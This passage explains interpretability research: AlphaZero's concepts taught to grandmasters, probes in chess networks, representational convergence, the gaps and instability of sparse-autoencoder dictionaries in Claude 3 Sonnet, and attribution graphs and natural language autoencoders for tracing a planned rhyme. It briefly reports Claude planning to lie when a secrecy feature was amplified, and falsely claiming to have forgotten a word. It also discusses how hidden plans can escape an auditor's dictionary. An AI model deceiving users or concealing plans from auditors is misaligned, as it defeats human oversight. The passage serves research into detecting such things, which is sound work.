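The researchers recruited four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. Each player first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

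| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. An error that small is hard to reconcile with the mixture of rises and falls. If the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be more than chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published error suggests.

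In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero planned to move it to e3 as well, but only after first playing it to g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. This tempts Black to attack the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, which leaves Black's king a little weaker. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but would be losing without the Black pawn on h6. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever". Their score for this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

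A chess player can follow every step of this plan, and the auditor doesn't have to decode it from the activations because the search outputs it as a list of moves. It is much harder to describe what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. In another of those puzzles, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the shared concept is using tactical threats to improve the player's pieces and restrict the opponent's, but say their description may not capture it fully.

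They also tried to describe the new concepts by linking them to human-labelled ones, as one might explain the Dutch word *gezellig* through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". The resulting graph contained 29% of all possible links, far too many to give a neat definition. For example, the bishop concept was linked to "space", the amount of the board a player controls.

The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or only learned to look harder for strange, engine-like moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no puzzles from an untaught concept for comparison. If the grandmasters had improved just as much on those, the gain would have been general. Schut and colleagues argue that elite players already work with engines and routinely look for moves that are not obvious, so a little extra prompting should matter less. That is plausible, but it doesn't replace the comparison.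 The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

The student networks provide some evidence for both explanations. Training on one concept's prototypes also improved their play in random positions, so the prototypes taught something general. But for two concepts that Schut tested, students improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, even after allowing for how easy each group was to learn, so part of what they learned was specific. Nobody has run the equivalent test on people, or checked whether players can sort unfamiliar positions into the same groups as AlphaZero's vector does.

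### What a failed probe shows

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the representations in another strong chess network become "alien" in its deeper layers. The network is a transformer, like most language models, and plays at grandmaster level without any search. It has 270 million parameters in 18 layers. The researchers probed four of these layers for six human concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight).

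The best probes reached about 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Guessing would give 50% if positions with and without a concept were equally common, so the probes found little at that layer.

At least three explanations fit this drop. The network may have used the human concept to work out something else and then discarded it, just as the delivery computer in the earlier example could turn an address into "next left" and then delete the address. It may still have the concept in a form that the probes can't detect. Or it may have replaced the concept with one that people lack. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in AlphaZero, where probes for threats and for the difference in material did best in early layers and much worse later. They concluded that the network had either discarded the information after using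 it or encoded it nonlinearly, neither of which requires an unfamiliar concept.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried a small nonlinear probe. Success where the linear probes had failed would have pointed to a different encoding. The nonlinear probe did worse than the linear probes overall, with 57% to 67% accuracy on standard positions. But the full test suite has only 1,500 positions, which may be too little data for a more flexible probe, so its failure in the deeper layers is weak evidence against a different encoding.

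They then tested the probes on 240 new expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. The researchers take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. The network also plays much worse in Chess960, which supports their interpretation, but a probe trained on ordinary positions could lose accuracy on unusual ones even if the network still recognised the concept.

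Schut's results for AlphaZero also count against a general rule that human concepts fade with depth, because vectors for themes from the same test suite still worked in 90% to 92% of cases in AlphaZero's last layers. The comparison is loose, since Schut tested whether a vector scored one line of play above another, while Lomasov and colleagues classified positions, and the two networks have different designs. Still, a low score for a familiar concept doesn't establish that a network has an unfamiliar one. An auditor needs positive evidence for that, such as a direction that changes the network's moves and that no combination of human concepts predicts.

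### How alien should we expect machine concepts to be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posed the diamond-maximiser problem, expects the internal concepts of advanced AI to be very alien. The argument is that training rewards accurate predictions and successful actions, so a network has no reason to use human concepts where others work better. In an extreme thought experiment, an AI predicts a person's approval by simulating the quantum fields that make up her body. This works perfectly while she is there to give her opinion. When she is absent, the AI has to define "what she would approve of" in its own terms, and many physical quantities could have matched her approval until then.

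Critics reply that training such a system to predict what people write would give it constant practice at translating between quantum fields and human words. But this might teach it only to predict what people say, like the human simulator in the SmartVault example. Another objection is that no real network would have enough computing power to simulate quantum fields. It would have to summarise, and its summaries may be similar to ours.

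John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that AIs and humans will share many concepts, because the world itself makes some summaries useful to almost any learner. The temperature of a gas, for example, sums up most of what matters about its molecules to anyone who isn't studying them one by one. *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, a dialogue between two researchers called John and David, sets out a strong version, in which human minds already use every basic type of concept that is natural in our world. These are roughly the types that nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases can express. On this view, an AI could have concepts that people have no word for, but people could always make one up.

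John's main argument is that if some other type of concept were useful for understanding the world, it would be odd for human minds not to have evolved to use it. He allows that new types might become natural if the environment changed greatly, for instance because AI took over. The dialogue also proposes a test of this version of the hypothesis, which would be false if describing the flow of fluids naturally required a type of concept that matched nothing in human language.

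McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in a network that had never seen human play, as Wentworth's view predicts. Yet some of the best players in the world missed three-quarters of the puzzles that Schut and colleagues built from AlphaZero's concepts, so human expertise had not covered all of them. The players' later improvement gives Wentworth's view limited support, since it shows at most that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts. The researchers had discarded every concept that they couldn't teach to another network, and could find only those that correspond to a single direction. This selection might have excluded concepts that people could never learn.

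*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related prediction that networks in general converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. One reason to expect this is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. The paper's main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar.

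One way to measure such agreement is to give a vision model $n$ pictures and a language model their captions. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ items whose activations are closest to it in the first model, and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ closest in the second. The score is the average overlap,

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If each model lists the ten nearest neighbours of every item and the two lists share three on average, the score is 0.3.

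Even with a high score, an auditor would need a translation. The delivery computer's driving times would match a street map fairly well on which corners are close together, but the inspector would still have to work out which pair of numbers was Mill Lane. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity (2026)* states the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform", which the auditor would have to find. Convergence should make the transform easier to find, because neighbouring corners in one record would usually be neighbours in the other.

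Recent work makes the evidence for convergence look less secure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* reports that better performance goes with greater similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the measurements themselves in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)*, their result means that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as representations get larger.

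*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds a philosophical objection. Measures of this kind detect correlations, so they can't determine which of several correlated things a network represents. The reporter that mistook a lamp for a diamond had the same problem. The paper suggests studying what a representation does in a task. In chess, researchers can do this by checking whether a vector changes the choice of move. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* accepts that different models' representations align but rejects Huh and colleagues' explanation. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations could not converge to them.

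Even if different networks have very similar representations, people's may differ. *Brain-Language Model Alignment (2025)* predicts that if brains share the same ideal representation, language models should become more similar to recorded brain activity as they approach it. Convergence also has a simpler possible explanation than a shared reality. Vision and language models learn largely from photographs and text that people produced, so they may resemble one another, and us, because of what people chose to record. This explanation doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned without human games, but chess is a very small domain with fixed rules, so similarities there are little evidence about concepts for anything else.

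## Claude 3 Sonnet: what a dictionary of millions of features left out

Researchers who study Sokoban or chess can build their methods around one game, but auditors of a general language model need a dictionary that covers almost any subject people write about. The first dictionaries came from small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They found millions of features, including some for secrecy and betrayal, but thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list.

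### Thirty-four million features

The SAEs read the activations halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and each of the three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features in use (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
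| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A feature counted as dead if it stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. (An entry for something even rarer than that could also count as dead.)

Many of the other features were convincing. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. When they held a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum, the model planned in its written notes to lie to the user.

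Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the dictionaries were by comparing their features with information the model could recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. For each concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five features most active on the last token. The model wrote a description of what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept. Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

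They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. For a dictionary with $N$ features in use, the chance that a concept had a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below $1/N$. In the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in every 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. The SAEs had trained on text much like the model's own training data, so the researchers could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' data or in the model's data mattered more.

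A plan could easily be rarer than a London borough. The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, so a plan that the model forms only when it acts as an assistant might not have occurred there at all. (The features did carry over to conversations, which helps with concepts that ordinary text also contains.)

A concept with no feature of its own may still be in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. But an auditor would have to notice the combination among hundreds of active features and probably suspect what it meant.

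### What a score of 69% allows

Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of a feature that the dictionary lists and 2 units of one that it does not, at right angles to each other. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two directions, each of length 1. The dictionary reconstructs the first part perfectly and leaves out the second:

$$x = 3u + 2v, \qquad \hat{x} = 3u$$

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = 3^2 + 2^2 = 13, \qquad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = 2^2 = 4, \qquad 1 - \tfrac{4}{13} = \tfrac{9}{13} \approx 0.69$$

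The dictionary explains 69% of the activation's squared length, slightly more than the minimum for Claude 3 Sonnet, but none of $v$. If a later layer starts a plan whenever $v$ exceeds 1 unit, the model will carry out the plan, but an auditor who reads only $\hat{x}$ will not detect it.

A much better score would not rule this out. With 10 units of $u$ and 1 of $v$, the dictionary explains 100/101 of the squared length, or 99%, but a later layer can still give the missing unit of $v$ any weight. The score limits the size of the missing part, but not what it represents or how strongly it affects behaviour.

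A low score doesn't prove that a concept is missing, either, because SAEs that penalise the sum of the amounts tend to set those amounts too low. If an activation is 3 units of $u$ and the SAE returns 2, it explains only 89%, even though it has found the only feature there.

In real models, a small part of an activation can influence the output more than a much larger part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that divided a model's representation of a concept into two parts. The smaller part, with 6% to 7% of the variance, came from directions chosen for their influence on the words the model would produce. When the researchers swapped this part for the corresponding part of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect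 in only 5% of trials. An auditor therefore can't assume that the largest parts of an activation matter most, although, as Shi and colleagues note, the experiment did not test whether an SAE would have missed the smaller part.

### Other reasons for a gap

A dictionary can also fail on a common concept, because the sparsity penalty can favour entries that don't match the model's own directions. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" by two directions at right angles, and each is active by one unit on "short". Separate entries for the two would have coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore pushes training towards an entry for "short" that also includes the "begins with S" direction,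 which researchers call absorption. The "begins with S" feature then stays inactive on "short", although the reconstruction is as good as before.

Shi and colleagues report a case like this in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and a feature for that word carried the information about its first letter instead. Average absorption rates in the study reached about 35% and rose with larger and sparser dictionaries, though the measurements covered only spelling and used thresholds set by hand. If absorption also affects concepts such as deception, an auditor could watch a well-tested deception feature and miss a particular kind of deception because a separate feature represents it.

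Splitting spreads one concept over several entries. Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Finer entries can be useful, but they need not correspond to finer concepts in the model. Shi and colleagues cite a mathematical example in which the data contain two features, yet a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries gets a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. A plan that an SAE split this way could appear as many weak features that each look unimportant.

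Some representations do not fit the form of a dictionary entry, which is a single direction. The network that learned modular addition placed its numbers on circles, and other researchers have found circles for days and months in language models. An SAE can cover such a circle with separate entries for short stretches of it, but those entries don't show that the stretches form a circle. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, SAEs needed far more entries to describe such shapes than the shapes had dimensions. An SAE may also leave out information that is active almost all the time, because including it would add to the sparsity penalty on nearly every token.

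A computation may also extend over several layers. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on one layer, which contains everything that earlier layers have added to the list but nothing that later layers will add. They believe that many features in large models are spread over layers, and said they did not know how to solve the problem. Similarly, no single snapshot of the Sokoban network could show the source of its preference for shorter routes, which came from how its activations changed from tick to tick.

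### What is in the unexplained part

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether this dark matter was just noise. They ran publicly available SAEs on about 247,000 activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and tried to predict each SAE's error using weighted sums of the original activation's values.

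Much of the error was predictable. Depending on the SAE, the predictions accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its components, and for 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The errors are therefore systematic, and an auditor who checks a small dictionary against a larger one may find that both fail in the same places.

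More features reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve for the unexplained fraction of the variance in a dictionary of $m$ features:

$$1 - \mathrm{FVE} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 features leaves 31% unexplained, one of about a million leaves 22%, and no dictionary of this type gets below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation, so a better method or a much larger dictionary might get below it.

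Engels and colleagues think the unpredictable part of the error is the main obstacle. As the dictionaries grew, this part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided the number of active features was fixed. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than the other SAE reconstructed the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. They infer that the unpredictable part contains fewer ordinary features that an SAE could still find. It still matters to the model, because adding either part of the error back to a reconstruction improved the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

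Published figures for dark matter are easy to confuse because they measure different things. Shi and colleagues compare several:

| Model | What the researchers measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance in the activations that the SAEs left unexplained | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | The same, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | About 19% |
| An 18-layer language model | Influence of the input on the output that passed through unexplained errors | 39% |
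| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which the researchers felt they had a satisfying explanation | About 25% |

The figure for the 18-layer model comes from a dictionary designed to follow computation across layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer, with the same total number of features, left 63% of the influence unexplained. These percentages cannot be converted into one another, and none is an estimate of how much of a model people understand.

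### Different dictionaries from the same model

An SAE begins training with random numbers set by a value called the seed. If SAEs found the model's own concepts, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For one part of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and with several designs of SAE. The problem was worse in SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features than in those that penalise the sum of the amounts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a full list of the features the model uses.

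The proportion varies widely. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with two much smaller dictionaries, of 3,072 features each, in which 94% of one dictionary's features had a close match in the other.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines which features fail to reappear from one run to the next. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mattered less individually and mostly responded to uncommon surface patterns in the text. Together, however, they occupied much the same region of the activations in each run. Similarly, one person could locate points in a field by their distances north and east, and another by their distances north-east and north-west. The two pairs of directions are different, but either can give the position of every point.

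This makes seed dependence less alarming for a dictionary as a whole, but it is still a problem for an auditor who wants to name single features, probably most of all for rare concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the distinct features from several runs and got more stable dictionaries that explained as much variance as before. Training several dictionaries therefore seems sensible, although they could all still omit the same plan.

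Artificial data give a more direct test, because the researchers choose the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on data made from 256 known features, which shared a space of 64 numbers, with up to about eight active at a time. All 200 SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. Even in the most successful setting, an average of 3.6% of the true features had a close match in the dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed the data using different combinations of features, and the share of their features that was active was 10 to 28 times as large as in the true description. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

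Plascencia used the simplest type of SAE and a strict standard for a match, and results vary widely between SAE designs. Shi and colleagues report another artificial test in which one design recovered 99.9% of the features and another recovered 0.03%. An auditor of a real model has no list of true features to check which design suits it.

Board games come closest to providing such a list. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a language model that had learned chess from records of moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48 for identifying facts about the board with single features and 0.85 for reconstructing the board from groups of features. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures. The information was in the activations, but the SAEs extracted it less reliably than probes trained by researchers who knew what to look for.

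### Larger dictionaries and narrower ones

The obvious remedy is to train larger dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a mathematical reason to expect this to work. They assume that a model builds every activation from a few members of a fixed set of "atomic" features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. Under certain conditions on the data, a good enough dictionary of size $m$ must recover feature $i$ if

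$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where $M$ is the number of atomic features and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the features too rare to be among the $m$ most common. As the dictionary grows, this total shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features.

Under the theory, features in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. General features that seemed to vanish through splitting sometimes returned at larger sizes, and in one example the splitting disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once.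 Some reported splitting may therefore come from limiting the number of active features too strictly.

This is good evidence that dictionaries find something real and stable, at least in embedding models. But the theory guarantees recovery only of common features. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of the dictionary's size, so doubling that number requires four times as many entries. In simulations, the SAEs recovered many more features than the theory guarantees. The theory also assumes that activations are exact sums of a few fixed directions, but the circles and the persistent part of the error give some reason to doubt this.

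Computation is a further limit. Templeton and colleagues estimated that, with their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. Producing one public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

Training a dictionary for one subject takes less compute. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with an ordinary SAE. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a large collection of web text for similar passages, then trained the SAE further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. The new dictionary had features for many more of the rare words in physics than one trained further on general text.

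They also changed how training combines the losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ on $N$ examples. Instead of the plain average, they minimised

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right).$$

This is close to the plain average when $t$ is near zero and close to the worst loss when $t$ is large. For example, if the SAE has a loss of 1 on each of three examples and a loss of 5 on a fourth that contains a rare concept, the average is 2, but the formula gives about 4.3 with $t=2$. Training therefore puts much more weight on reducing the fourth loss. Dictionaries trained this way covered rare concepts better but gave less precise control over individual concepts.

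An auditor who uses this method needs a rough guess about where to look, though it can be much vaguer than the guess a probe needs. In another experiment, five short biographies were enough to guide the search, so a guess like "something to do with physics" might be enough to find a rare physics concept. But an auditor who has no idea what subject a plan concerns can't collect the examples needed to start the search.

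Dictionaries may be most useful for discovery, which is what Peng and colleagues recommended them for in their 2025 position paper. For example, an auditor might search for an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher might search for one that predicts patients' health.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it could not do, and it claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflict was active just before its answer, and they say they might not have thought to look for it. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. They also remark that an SAE would not have assumed that Othello-GPT represented discs as black or white, though some SAEs did poorly on Othello.

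An incomplete dictionary can still be useful for discovery, because one surprising feature can be valuable even if a million others are missing. It is much less useful to an auditor who needs to show that a model has no harmful plan. One later audit of a model with a hidden objective failed because the dictionary it used lacked the necessary feature.

### Features that nobody can label

The researchers and the model both had the concept of each London borough, so the boroughs missing from the dictionary were not an ontology mismatch. The researchers could presumably have trained a probe for any of them from labelled sentences. More features or better-chosen text might also have added the missing entries to the dictionary.

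The ontology problem proper arises when the dictionary contains the right feature but nobody can work out what it stands for. The feature might respond consistently to certain inputs and change the model's behaviour when researchers steer with it, yet people can't see what those inputs have in common. A larger dictionary would not help, because the feature is already there. An inspector with only a street map would at first have this problem with the delivery computer's patch of doors within twelve minutes of the depot. AlphaZero's concepts came close to being such a case, since another network could learn from their examples but Schut and colleagues struggled to say what the examples shared.

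Published labels make it hard to judge how common this is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that weaker activations included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They reply that the strongest activations affect behaviour most, and these were nearly all about the bridge. The label therefore describes the feature's strongest activations well, but not most of its activity.

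A feature's label may mean little even if it passes an automatic test. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which a language model used each feature's description to predict when the feature would be active. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90, while SAEs whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values as the rest trained normally scored 0.87. Most of the score therefore did not depend on learning the right directions.

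A feature with no good label might also be a fragment of a familiar concept. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, an SAE spread a simple two-way distinction about position in a sentence over at least ten features. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and an auditor who examined only one could easily have taken it for an alien concept. Checking which features are active together can help identify such fragments. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method correctly grouped the features for colours, for days and for temperatures, where comparing the features' directions had failed. If people still can't name anything that the features in such a group have in common, that is stronger evidence that the model is using a concept people lack.

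## A planned rhyme in Claude, read as features and as sentences

Dictionaries of features have gaps, but in 2025 Anthropic researchers used one to find a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was planning to end a line of verse with the word "rabbit". A year later, another Anthropic team used a tool that describes activations in English sentences to look for the same plan in a newer model.

### A line that Claude could have improvised

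In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could improvise this line, writing a sensible sentence and then, at the last word, choosing one that both fits and rhymes. It could also choose "rabbit" first and write towards it. Either method could produce the same text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the team expected improvisation and set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

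### From features to an attribution graph

An SAE lists the features active at one layer but does not show how one feature leads to another. For that, the team used a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It is a network that learns to imitate the model's MLPs with a small number of active features:

$$a^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

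Here $x^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ is the list of feature amounts, and $\sigma$ sets amounts below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP's output, $\hat{y}^\ell$, uses features from layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers. As with an SAE, training minimises the imitation error plus a sparsity penalty. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a rough copy of the original model, called the replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token in 50% of tests, which left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns at the values that the original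 model computed. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it by a different mechanism.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected copy at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. An arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

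where $a_s$ is the amount of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To take invented numbers, suppose a "rhymes with *it*" feature has the amount 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, and a "carrot" feature has the amount 3 and a connection of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, for a total of 3.2. If the threshold is 1.5, the "rabbit" feature is active, but without the rhyme feature it would not be.

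A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. An automatic procedure typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes remain. People then label each feature by hand, looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to, and they group features that play a similar role. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

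The graphs always leave two parts of the model's computation unexplained. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues started from the output "rabbit" and traced the arrows backwards. They found much of the important computation at the newline token between the two lines. At that token, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. These then activated features that promoted "rabbit" as the next token when the model reached the end of the line.

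A second graph, traced back from the word "like", showed that the planned word influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". The second half of Hanna and Ameisen's test for planning requires this kind of evidence.

The researchers then changed the features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also injected a "green" feature, taken from another poem, the model wrote a line that made sense but ended in "green", which didn't rhyme. They tried this intervention at one token after another, and it changed the last word only at the newline.

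They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. A poem about boxes of books, for example, continued "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". One line they print as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

These are ordinary word features. The "green" feature is active on the word in many contexts, including misspellings, so its label doesn't indicate planning. The same was true of the accountant features in Qwen-3. The researchers could tell that "rabbit" was part of a plan from where its feature was active and what the feature affected.

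### Half of the poems and a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have had no feature for the word, or that the model may not always plan. An auditor who found no such features in a poem could not tell which explanation applied. "Rabbit" and "green" are common words, and the tests on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that a dictionary would more often lack a feature for a rare word.

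The same uncertainty affects the method as a whole. Even for the roughly one quarter of prompts where it gave them satisfying insight, the researchers say they understood only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They think there is a very significant chance that the method would miss a computation that matters for safety, and they would treat finding no problem as only modest evidence that a model was safe.

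### A dictionary made of sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the fixed list of features with free text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The **verbaliser** receives an activation and writes a description of it. Its prompt is always the same, except that the activation, suitably scaled, takes the place of one token's starting list of numbers.
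- The **reconstructor** receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer that the activation came from, with a final step that converts its own activation at the last token into the answer.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 .$$

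The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. As with an SAE, they measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Training could produce a code that the two models can use but no person can follow. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up.

The researchers therefore give both models a "warm start". They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

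Reinforcement learning then replaces imitation. The verbaliser describes new activations and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from those descriptions. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs in the paper.

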